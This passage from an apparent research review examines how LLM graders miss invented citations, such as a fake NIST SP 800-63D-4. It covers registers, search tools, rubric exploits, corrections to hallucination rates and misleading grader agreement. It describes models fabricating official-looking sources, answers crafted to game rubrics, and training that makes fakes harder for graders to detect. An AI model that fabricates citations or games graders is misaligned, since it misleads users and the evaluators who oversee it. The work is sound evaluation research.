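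Confident wording is therefore more of a concern for invented standards than for ordinary factual errors. Suppose two answers give the correct 15-character rule, but one confidently cites SP 800-63D-4 and the other cites the real SP 800-63B-4 with a hedge. A grader that can't distinguish the real document from the invented one would treat these as two correct answers with different wording, much like the pairs in the first row, and would probably prefer the confident fake citation to the hedged real one.

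The lack of an effect on single answers may not hold for other graders. GPT-4o-mini had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", so it could not make a small deduction. A grader using a scale from 1 to 10 could take off a point for hedging without calling the answer wrong. GPT-4o-mini also had the correct answer, which made the task very easy, and the result comes from one grader and one prompt. In EMBER, an earlier benchmark, graders penalised expressions of uncertainty both in single answers and in pairs, as Datta and Baitalik acknowledge.

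Their hedges also apply to the whole answer, which is different from being sure of the rule and unsure only of the document number. No study here combines confident and hedged wording with real and invented citations, as the earlier four-version design would.

### Invented figures that prompt a decision

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), a study of financial forecasts, gives some idea of why an invented source can be as persuasive as a real one. Aggarwal asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. The models could give a probability, search the web or decline. The study is only indirect evidence about graders, because the models were making a decision rather than grading an answer.

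The models gave a forecast 24.5% of the time with a short panel of market figures and 37.6% of the time with a full, professional-looking panel. Aggarwal then replaced every figure in the full panel with figures from a different date, adjusted so that nothing looked inconsistent. The rate was 36.8%, equivalent to the rate with the genuine panel under a margin of 5 points. In a related test with seven models, the rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 50% with seven indicators.

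The models had no way to tell real panels from invented ones, so it isn't surprising that both had the same effect. It is more telling that either had an effect. Even the genuine figures couldn't answer the question, so the models were responding to a display that looked like evidence.

They did reject a display that was visibly wrong. On a set of stock-market questions, a full panel raised the forecast rate from 6.5% to 54%, but a panel for a different company or asset lowered it to 3.5%. A citation to an obviously unrelated document might similarly fail, but SP 800-63D-4 looks relevant to a question about passwords.

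The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of it. They gave forecasts 1.4% of the time for the short panel and 40.3% of the time for both the genuine panel and the fully invented one. Three other models nearly always gave a forecast, and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced unreadable output. The study is also a single-author preprint, and it doesn't establish that graders in general favor official-looking detail.

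Aggarwal also found that telling the models to decide first whether the question could be answered cut the forecast rate on the stock-market set from 54% to 10%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 48%. The models could evidently recognise an unanswerable question, but often didn't use that ability until instructed to.

### Credit for appearance or missing knowledge?

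The results of Yin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many grading errors come from credit for appearance when an invented citation supports a wrong claim. Their warning reduced errors by 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for Gemma and 40% for gpt-oss-120b. It gave the graders no new facts, so they could have avoided those errors with what they already knew. Credit for appearance may therefore account for about half of the failures in that test. The true share could be lower if the warning biased the graders against citations, or higher if they still gave some credit for appearance after the warning.

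That estimate doesn't apply when an answer cites an invented standard for a correct rule, because knowing the subject doesn't reveal that the standard is fake. The warning tells the grader to judge only the factual content and ignore whether the answer has references. A grader that followed it would give the answer citing the invented SP 800-63D-4 the same mark as the one citing the real SP 800-63B-4, so the fake would earn no extra credit but the grader would still miss it.

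Graders probably miss invented standards almost entirely because they lack the knowledge to recognise them as fake. Once a grader has missed the fake, credit for an official-looking citation could give the answer a higher mark than an honest answer with no source, and confident wording could decide a close comparison in the fake's favour. No published experiment seems to have measured how much either one raises the score.

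An answer that cites the correct standard is more useful than one that gives the same rule without a source, because the reader can check it. Removing credit for citations altogether would ignore this difference. A good grader should reward the real citation, but it can only do that fairly if it can identify which documents exist.

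## Do sources, registers or web search fix the problem?

A grader needs information from outside the answer to tell whether the documents it cites exist. A developer can give the grader a correct answer, a search tool or a register (an issuer's list of its publications and their status), or can rewrite the grader's instructions. Only a complete and current register settles whether a document exists. The other remedies mostly help with different faults, and search tools often lead graders to flag real documents as well as invented ones.

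### A correct answer for comparison

If the reference answer to the password question is "at least 15 characters", the answer citing the real SP 800-63B-4 and the one citing the invented SP 800-63D-4 match it equally well, because the reference doesn't mention NIST's publications.

Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, measured how often models choose the right answer without citing the right legal provision. Four models answered 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar exam, each with a verified answer and governing provision. The prompt asked for reasoning but not for citations. In criminal law, 24.0–42.4% of responses, depending on the model, chose the right option without citing the governing provision. Another 15.2–21.7% cited the provision but chose the wrong option. A grader given only the correct option as its reference would pass the first group and fail the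 second.

Some responses in the first group cited no law. Responses that chose correctly but cited only other provisions made up 18.0–41.0% of responses across the models and the two fields of law tested. Liao didn't separate real provisions from non-existent ones, and the strict matching may have counted some legitimate alternatives as misses.

A developer can also put the citation in the reference answer. The grader can then detect that SP 800-63D-4 isn't the expected document, which justifies a lower mark. But a mismatch doesn't show that the cited document is invented, since another real document might state the same rule.

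Graders also sometimes override the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 graders mark answers against them. Half of the answers matched the new reference. When the new reference was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the supplied reference.

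The effect nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the grader's own knowledge, so the graders could evidently follow the instructions but gave that knowledge priority over the reference. A random replacement is an extreme test because the reference is often absurd. When the reference was a plausible wrong answer, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions was 77.1%.

Lee and colleagues found larger effects when the replacement was a well-known name, about which a grader has stronger beliefs. Few graders have strong beliefs about a document number, so they will probably follow the reference for the number. They are more likely to go against the reference on what a rule requires. For example, a grader that learned NIST's old eight-character password minimum might reject the correct answer of 15 characters even when given the new rule.

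### A register with missing entries

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* is the most careful published test of a grader with a register. It uses superseded citations, not invented ones. The researchers drew 48 cases from the RFC Editor's index in which one internet standard had replaced another. For each case they wrote four answers to questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this topic?":

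- A faulty answer cites the old RFC on a date after its replacement.
- A matched control cites the new RFC on the same date.
- A second control cites the old RFC on a date before the replacement existed.
- A decoy cites an older RFC from a different pair, which a newer RFC updated without replacing.

The last three are correct, and the decoy identifies graders that flag any document with a newer one beside it. The researchers gave four graders the title, date and abstract of both RFCs, after removing any sentence from the abstracts that showed that one RFC had replaced the other.

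When given a correct line from the register, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults, and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A plain lookup in the same register would also have caught all 48, so using a language model did not improve detection of these faults.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the register, which made 24 of the replaced RFCs look current. They presented the damaged register in four ways: a plain statement that the RFC was in force, a statement that the register recorded no replacement, an unverified note from an automated tool, and the plain statement with a warning that the register was incomplete. Each cell below gives how many of the 24 faults were caught, then the number of false alarms on the 48 decoys.

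| Grader | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 11 / 5 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

Every grader did worse with the damaged register than with no register. Gemini lost 22 of its 23 catches. In 75 of the 77 misses, the grader raised no objection. The researchers repeated the test with a different random half of the replacements missing, and catches fell again for all four graders, including from 24 to 10 for GPT-5.5. Half of the deleted entries were the same in both rounds, so the second round is only partly new evidence.

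The third column matters to anyone designing such a register because the true statement "no replacement recorded" reduced catches almost as much as the false statement "in force" did.

Warnings restored most of the lost detections for three of the graders, although Claude's gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The false alarms also returned. Because the register was right about every decoy, a grader that weighed it sensibly against the texts had no reason to flag more decoys after a warning. The graders seem to have switched from relying on the register to relying on the texts.

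The reply format partly explains why graders did not report conflicts between the register and the texts. When the researchers let them report a conflict, Gemini did so on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none.

These results come from one collection of documents, with few items and a single run per prompt. The old and new RFCs also had nearly identical titles in 33 of the 48 cases, which made replacements easier to recognise from the texts, whereas an invented standard has no text to compare.

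Gaps in a register can cause two opposite errors. If the register omits a replacement, the superseded document looks current and the grader passes a faulty citation. If it omits a real publication, that document looks invented, and a grader that trusts the register wrongly flags it. The same grader would correctly flag the invented SP 800-63D-4, since no accurate register would list it. No published experiment has tested this, but checking against a complete register should catch nearly every invented number, and a simple program could do it.

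### Search tools

Most developers have no single register for everything an answer might cite, so they give the grader search tools. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested this approach with LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short legal texts. 1,000 are excerpts from US appellate briefs filed before 2022, half of them with planted faults. The other 300 are language models' statements of what a case decided. There are five kinds of fault: invented citations, mismatched case names, wrong page references, altered quotations and misrepresented rulings.

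Five models checked 390 of the texts, once from memory and once with up to 30 steps for searching sources including the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. Recall is the percentage of planted faults that a model found. Precision is the percentage of its flagged passages that contained a planted fault.

| Model | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools |
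|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2 | 84.4 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5 | 66.9 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5 | 65.0 | 45.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7 | 55.1 | 14.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 12.0 |

With tools, all five systems found more faults, but precision fell clearly for Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, rose from 45.2% to 55.0%, while Gemini's fell from 32.0% to 27.0%. About six in ten passages that GPT-5 flagged with tools had no planted fault. A few of those flags were justified, because it also found more than ten genuine citation errors that the lawyers had made.

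How well a model detects faults also depends on how it uses its tools. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the commercial coding tool Claude Code, had a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%. It missed more faults than GPT-5 did but had the best F1 score, 68.8%.

Many of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test texts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't match to a case. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as faulty, apparently because it treated a citation's absence from the database as evidence that it was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the others through other sources, such as the web.

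With tools, every model except Qwen3-8B found more than 80% of the invented citations. That is encouraging, but these citations had implausible numbers. A search for a subtler fake is more likely to return something close enough to mislead the grader.

Checking an invented citation by open-ended search also takes many steps, because no result confirms that the search is over. GPT-5 used 15.3 steps per text on average. Running out of steps caused 36.7% of its misses on invented citations, mismatched names and altered quotations. After a search returned nothing, it often ran the same search again instead of concluding that the case didn't exist.

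*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) looked more closely at false alarms, using a benchmark of 2,526 references to academic papers. Some references are real, and the others have one of 14 kinds of fault, such as an invented title or swapped authors. The false-alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 70.2% across 12 language models working from memory and a simple program that only checked whether a paper's digital identifier (DOI) worked.

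Database lookups raised GPT-5.1's catch rate from 84% to 97%, but also raised its false-alarm rate from 41% to 48%. With a lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the faults but wrongly flagged 43% of the real references, about 3.4 times its rate without the tool in the same round of testing. The models were prompted to cross-check several databases and tended to flag a reference as soon as one of them returned no match. Each database covers only some papers, so real papers are often missing from at least one database.

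These rates matter most where few references are faulty. Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share for a conference. At that level, only about 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, with or without the databases. For the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro working from memory, about 16% of flags would be correct, and it would miss over half of the faulty references.

Checking references by fixed rules first worked much better. Kim and colleagues wrote a program, bibtex-updater, that does this and passes only the uncertain references to a language model with search tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of the faults and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the real references. They treat this result as an upper limit because they developed the program alongside the benchmark. Still, it suggests that the problem lies more in how models interpret a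 failed search than in the search itself.

### Reading the cited document

A lookup can't catch a misattributed citation, such as SP 800-63A-4 for the password rule. In *HALLMARK*, a program that checked only DOIs caught 21.8% of the faults, because many of the faulty references had a working DOI or none.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that reads the sources. It splits an answer into claims, searches for each claim's source, and downloads web pages and PDFs where necessary. It then selects about 1,500 words of relevant text and judges separately whether the reference exists with the right details and whether it supports the claim. In one example, the claim cites a real paper on a question-answering benchmark and describes the questions as time-sensitive. The cited paper requires answers that don't change over time, so the grader passes the reference but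 fails the content.

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The grader's verdicts matched theirs on 97.0% of the reference verdicts and 87.9% of the content verdicts. An older grader, SAFE, which uses only search-engine snippets, matched them on 94.0% and 81.8%. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, so differences of a few points between the graders may not mean much.

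The benchmark includes questions about medical guidelines, which resemble standards more than research papers do, but the human check didn't cover those questions. Agreement also doesn't measure what share of invented references the grader catches, and the published comparison doesn't show how many of the 120 claims had invented references.

Fan and colleagues count a source that the grader can't locate as a hallucinated reference. This rule is reasonable for research papers with over a thousand citations, which make up half the material behind their research questions. It is much riskier for a local regulator's circular, which may never have appeared on an indexed page.

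### Better instructions

Rewriting the rubric is the easiest remedy. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) shows why vague rubrics cause trouble. A grader told to reward "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent answer with an invented 60-day return window when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

They measured this by having one model write answers that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A grader scored the answers, and another model, without seeing the scores, decided which ones were exploits. At first, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. They then used the failures to edit the criteria, for example by adding clauses about what not to reward or by capping the score of answers with a certain fault. The success rate fell to 36.0%, and agreement between graders barely changed.

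A similar clause for citations might be "Give no credit for a cited document that you cannot confirm." This would stop an invented standard from earning extra marks, but a grader without sources would also deny credit to many real citations. And more than a third of the attempts in the experiment still succeeded after the edits.

Instructions seem to work better when the evidence is already in the prompt. A pilot for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* included an instruction to check first whether the cited RFC had been replaced. Each grader's score was its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate on old RFCs that were still current. With the instruction, the score rose from 71 to 88 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 92 to 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though on only 24 cases. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had flagged 43 of 48 correct answers that cited an old RFC before it was replaced. Adding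 two worked examples to the prompt cut that to five.

Developers can also change the instructions of the model that writes the answers. Liao added one sentence that allowed models to reason without naming an article when unsure of its number. On civil-law questions, the share of responses citing an article fell from 71–90% to about 5% in three of the four models, while their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The fourth, Qwen3.6 Flash, still cited articles in 57% of its responses. The added sentence leaves graders fewer citations to check, but readers also lose the correct ones, and Liao didn't establish how many of the dropped citations were wrong.

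### A checking procedure for the password example

Taken together, these results favour a procedure in which a program looks up the document and a language model handles the parts that require reading. For the answer that cites "NIST SP 800-63D-4, Section 3.2" for the 15-character rule, it could work like this:

1. **Extract the identifier.** Record the issuer (NIST), the series (SP 800), the number (63D), the revision (4), the section (3.2) and the claim that the citation supports.
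2. **Look it up with the issuer.** Search NIST's own list of publications for exactly that identifier.
3. **Check the date and status.** If the document is there, confirm that it was in force on the date the question concerns.
4. **Check the clause.** Open the document, find the section and compare it with the claim.
5. **Return a verdict.** Report "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not found", with the evidence and the date of the lookup.

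The match in the second step has to be exact. SP 800-63-4 is a real document, so a loose search for "800-63" returns a result even when the citation is to the invented volume D. Similarly, Liao's program for matching Taiwanese statutes has rules that stop "Article 27" from matching "Article 271".

"Confirmed" should mean that the document exists, was in force on the right date and supports the claim. "Contradicted" should require positive evidence from the issuer, such as a complete list that omits the document, a notice of replacement, or a text that lacks the clause. Everything else is "not found". The running example and its variants would then be classified as follows.

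| Citation for the 15-character rule | What the check finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-63B-4, with the correct section | Current document, and the section contains the rule | Confirmed |
| SP 800-63D-4, Section 3.2 | NIST's list of the suite has no volume D | Contradicted |
| SP 800-63B-4, Section 3.1.1.9 | Current document, but no such section | Contradicted |
| SP 800-63A-4 | Current document, but on identity proofing | Contradicted |
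| SP 800-63B, 2020 edition | SP 800-63B-4 replaced it in July 2025 | Contradicted |

The verdict in the second row depends on where the program looked. NIST's own list is enough to contradict the claim that a volume D exists, but if the program had only run a web search and found no such document, the right verdict would be "not found".

People who check references by hand follow a similar order. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) checked citations in 2,950 papers by searching first for the link, identifier, page numbers or venue, and then for the title if those weren't enough. It counted a reference as invented only if the search found no matching work, or if the closest one differed in at least two important details. That rule deliberately gives authors the benefit of the doubt and might excuse SP 800-63D-4 as a typo for SP 800-63B-4. A checker can avoid guessing by reporting the nearest real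 entry beside its verdict.

The register experiment suggests that where the register is complete, developers should give the grader the program's verdict as final, because the graders there added nothing to a correct lookup. Where the register has known gaps, the grader should also see any other available evidence. Developers who add a warning about the gaps should measure how often the grader wrongly flags real standards and regulations, as well as how often it catches invented ones.

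Researchers who test such a checker should report "not found" separately from "contradicted", because only "contradicted" means the checker found evidence against the citation.

### Why "not found" does not prove invention

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning errors, separates two situations. If an answer must rest on a supplied document and the document doesn't support it, the answer has failed. If a checker can look anywhere for a source and finds none, the claim may still be true, so the correct label is "unknown".

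A search can miss a real standard for several reasons. The database may not cover its issuer, as with the 132 court citations that CourtListener couldn't match. The document may be too new, and Kim and colleagues warn that databases lag behind on recent papers. When they tested GPT-5.1 from memory on papers from 2024 and 2025, its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 76%. The answer may use an old or informal version of the number, or the issuer may have withdrawn the document and removed its page.

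The lookup can also fail. About a fifth of Claude Code's calls to CourtListener in the LePhantomCite test were invalid, often because the model guessed how to call the tool. A program that treats a failed request as an empty result would report real documents as missing. Even when a page loads properly, a model that only summarises it can wrongly deny that something exists. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026), a self-published manual, describes an automated summary that reported three real product features as non-existent.

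A small gap in coverage has a large effect because most citations are real. Suppose 2% of citations are invented and a register lists 95% of real documents. As with unrecognised citations, only about 29% of the citations missing from the register would be invented. If a second register has the same coverage and its gaps are unrelated to the first one's, about 89% of the citations missing from both would be invented. This is why Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it, or when its details conflict with a record, and sending the rest to a person. The gaps probably overlap, since a new or local document tends to be missing everywhere, so 89% is probably too high.

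An issuer's register is better evidence than any number of general databases if it covers the whole series. The RFC index is unusually complete because it marks skipped numbers as "Not Issued". Most regulators don't list the numbers they skipped.

### Standards behind a paywall

The fourth step of the procedure often fails for standards that the issuer sells, because the free catalogue entry doesn't include the clauses. No published test seems to measure how much this affects graders of standards.

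The nearest evidence comes from the wrong page references in LePhantomCite, because the official page numbers of many US court opinions are available only in the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. Of the opinions the models retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 with tools found 52.8% of the wrong page references, compared with 95.2% of the altered quotations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, report earlier results for the same benchmark, in which GPT-5 caught every invented citation but only 18.2% of the wrong page references. They attribute the low figure to missing information rather than a lack of ability. The two page-reference figures are too far apart to give a firm rate, but wrong page references were GPT-5's weakest category both times.

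A database that is free to the public can still block programs. Liu and colleagues note that CanLII, which gives the public free access to most Canadian judgments, didn't allow automated agents at the time of their paper. A standards body could likewise let people browse its catalogue but block an automated grader's requests.

A checker that can't open a standard should report what it did confirm, for instance "document confirmed, clause not checked". Soldani does something similar in his manual. Before the second edition, he rechecked the identity, edition and currency of each cited standard with its issuer, and he tells readers that he didn't recheck what each one requires. A search tool may find a consultant's summary of the unchecked clause, which can support the rule but is weak evidence for the clause number. Where the clause matters, as it would for a pressure vessel, someone with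 a copy of the standard has to read it.

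## How do missed fabrications distort hallucination rates and model rankings?

Evaluations that use a grader usually report the raw share of answers it accepted or rejected, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a model cites an invented standard in 10% of its answers. The grader catches 30% of those answers and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. In 1,000 answers, that gives:

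| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No invented citation | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The grader reports a fabrication rate of 7.5%, which is fairly close to the true rate of 10% only because 45 false alarms partly offset 70 misses.

If $\pi$ is the true rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the reported rate is

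$$r = \pi c + (1-\pi)f$$

With these values of $c$ and $f$, the grader overstates any true rate below about 6.7% and understates any rate above it. It also understates improvement. If a new version of the model halves the true rate to 5%, the reported rate only falls from 7.5% to 6.25%, and a model that never invented anything would still have a reported rate of 5%.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the standard correction:

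$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{r-f}{c-f} = \frac{0.075-0.05}{0.30-0.05} = 0.10$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula works only if the grader catches fabrications more often than it raises false alarms.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is unstable when this difference is small. In the example, if the researcher had measured the catch rate on 100 planted answers and the false-alarm rate on 100 controls, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected 10% would run from zero to a little over 25%.

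Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the controls, because 90% of the answers have no invented citation and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects them all. Adding 900 more controls would narrow the interval to roughly 1–19%, while adding 900 more planted answers would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten answers of each kind, and using the results to divide the rest of the checking.

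No correction can help if the grader reports no defects, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human review confirmed 23 defects.

The grader behind that gate noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate used neither its notes nor its scores. The rubric had no category for most of the faults, so the grader scored 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". An invented standard could similarly be scored as a style problem and left out of a count of factual errors.

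The rates in the formula must also count the same thing. If a grader catches 30% of invented citations, each independently of the others, it will flag about 66% of answers that contain three, so using a per-citation catch rate to correct a per-answer rate would give the wrong result. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reported 10% could mean a true rate of 29–56% with a grader as weak as theirs. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because their catch rate counts recurring types of defect and the reported rate doesn't.

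### When planted fabrications are easier or harder to catch

Researchers normally measure a grader's catch rate on planted fabrications, then use it to correct the observed rate of fabrications that a model produced on its own. If the grader catches the two kinds at different rates, the corrected rate will be wrong even with unlimited data.

Suppose the grader catches 30% of the planted fabrications but only 15% of the natural ones. It would report 6%, and the correction would turn that into 4%, further from the true 10% than the raw figure. If it caught 60% of the natural ones, it would report 10.5% and the corrected rate would be 22%. In general,

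$$\hat{\pi} = \pi \times \frac{c_{\text{natural}} - f}{c_{\text{planted}} - f}$$

The correction works even when fabrications are more common in one set than in the other. A researcher can measure the catch rate on a set in which half the answers contain a fake and use it to correct a rate of 10%, because the formula needs only how often the grader flags answers with and without a fake. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to newer methods partly because it remains valid under some differences between the two sets, but it fails if the catch rate itself changes.

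Existing tests give reason to expect such a change, since every grader in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* did worse when a different model wrote the fabrications. A correction based on easy fakes, such as the implausible numbers in LePhantomCite, would underestimate the true rate.

Even careful studies can leave this assumption untested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. The researchers measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and used them to correct results from 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs from two human reviewers, but the 164 did not, and the researchers acknowledge assuming that the same error rates apply.

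For invented standards, the direct solution is to look up every citation in a random sample of the model's own answers and measure what share of the fakes the grader catches. This is slow when fakes are rare. If 2% of answers contain an invented citation, someone would have to check about 5,000 answers to find 100 that do.

### A worse model with a better score

Different models make different kinds of errors, so a grader's catch rate can vary from one model to the next. Suppose model A invents well-formed standard numbers in 20% of its answers, while model B makes more visible errors in 12%. With no false alarms, the grader reports:

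| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 20% | 12% |
| Share of faulty answers the grader catches | 20% | 80% |
| Reported error rate | 4.0% | 9.6% |

Model A is wrong more often but appears to be less than half as error-prone as B.

Correcting both scores with the same catch rate, whatever its value, still leaves A wrongly ahead. For example, the average catch rate of 50% would give 8% for A and 19.2% for B. Recovering the true rates of 20% and 12% requires a separate catch rate for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of measured error rates across models assumes the grader behaves the same way on each of them.

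For these true rates, the ranking reverses whenever the grader catches A's errors less than 60% as often as B's. A gap that large is plausible for a weak grader. By the rough conversion used earlier for *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, GPT-4o-mini caught about 34% of fabrications and 76% of logical reversals, a ratio of about 45%. GPT-4o's ratio was about 67%, high enough to keep the correct ranking in this example.

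The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of one model. If the old version invents badly formed numbers in 20% of answers and the grader catches 80% of them, the reported rate is 16%. If training teaches the new version the correct format but not which documents exist, it might still invent numbers in 20% of answers while the grader catches only 20% of them, which would reduce the reported rate to 4%. The developer would see a fourfold improvement, although users would get just as many invented standards, and those would be harder to recognise.

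False alarms can also reverse a ranking. A model that cites real but obscure circulars may score worse than one that never names a source, because the grader doesn't recognise the circulars.

### Why agreement between graders is weak evidence

Developers who trust a result because several graders agree can be misled, as Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) show in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score answers from 32 models to 100 writing tasks, at 11 settings of temperature, which controls randomness, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

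The three graders ranked the models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. On individual answers, the correlation between their scores was 0.72. It was 0.67 on a stricter measure that also counts it as disagreement when one grader consistently gives higher marks.

The near-perfect rankings are less impressive than they look because most of the models were easy to tell apart. They ranged from raw ones not trained to follow instructions to advanced reasoning models, and their average scores ran from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Averaging over 100 tasks also cancels out random errors in individual scores, but not errors that all the graders make, such as accepting the same invented standard.

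In one task, a model wrote a pitch for a for-profit tutoring company in China, and the graders gave it more than 9 out of 10. According to Song and colleagues, all of them missed that China's 2021 "Double Reduction" policy had banned that type of business. When the researchers made the graders write down relevant knowledge before scoring, GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7 and Claude 6.5, but Gemini still gave it 9.9. At least two of the graders therefore had information about the ban that they hadn't applied the first time. Unlike a fabrication, though, the error in the pitch was leaving out a real regulation.

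Some of the agreement also came from the rubric. When the graders wrote their own rubrics for answers from two of the models, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, raised the correlation to about 0.62. If a shared rubric has no item for whether a cited document exists, the graders may all skip that check and still agree perfectly.

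Song and colleagues attribute most of the original agreement to a shared response to surface features such as formatting and a confident tone. That fits the tutoring example, but they had no human ratings to show which scores were right. They also argue that using three companies' models rules out shared training data as an explanation. This is doubtful, because separate companies can train on much of the same public text.

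Studies with known correct labels measure shared errors more directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine graders on a panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. The study converts the average correlation between the graders' errors, $\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent graders:

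$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

where $k$ is the number of graders. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight graders were worth 3.51, and that varying the model family or the style of prompt didn't remove the shared errors.

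Suppose 10% of answers cite an invented standard, and three graders each miss 70% of these fakes and never raise false alarms. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 34% of the fakes, and only 3.7% of the answers that all three passed would contain one. If they missed exactly the same fakes, 7.2% of the passed answers would contain one, the same as with a single grader. Real panels probably fall between these extremes. For obscure standards, the graders may miss mostly the same fakes, because none of them is likely to have seen a full list of what the issuer published.

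A different kind of grader may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other grader's confident errors. The results didn't establish whether this came from shared training, unstated scoring conventions or something else.

Shared errors can also spread across a whole field. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found OpenAI's models were the most common graders. They warn that a grader may have the same weaknesses as the model it evaluates. If many studies use closely related graders, similar results across those studies are weaker confirmation than they appear.

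The review also found that, where studies had checked, graders often agreed moderately to strongly with human experts. Agreement with experts is better evidence but, as with the Colombian grader, it is a poor measure of how well a grader catches rare faults. The grader in the opening example would agree with a perfect expert on 88.5% of answers while missing 70% of the fakes. A grader that never flagged anything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.28 for the first grader and zero for the second, so it reveals the problem better than the raw percentage does.

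### What happens when a model revises its answers

A grader's errors matter more when another system acts on its reports. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions set requirements that a program can check, such as length, format and keywords. A grader read each of 1,080 responses without seeing the instruction and reported faults. The model that had written the response then revised it, and the program checked the result.

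| Feedback to the model | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% |
| Report from a grader that couldn't see the task | 70% |
| Only told to revise | 87% |
| Report from a grader that could see the task | 88% |
| Exact list of failed requirements | 90% |

When the model revised using reports from a grader that was not given the task, it fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. The grader had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as faults, and the other 146 were side effects of changes elsewhere. When the researchers only told the model to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller set of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68% over three rounds of revising from the grader's reports.

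This experiment tested instruction following, not citations, and hiding the whole task is more extreme than most real set-ups. When the grader saw the user's request without the specific requirements, the drop was smaller but still clear, at 8 percentage points.

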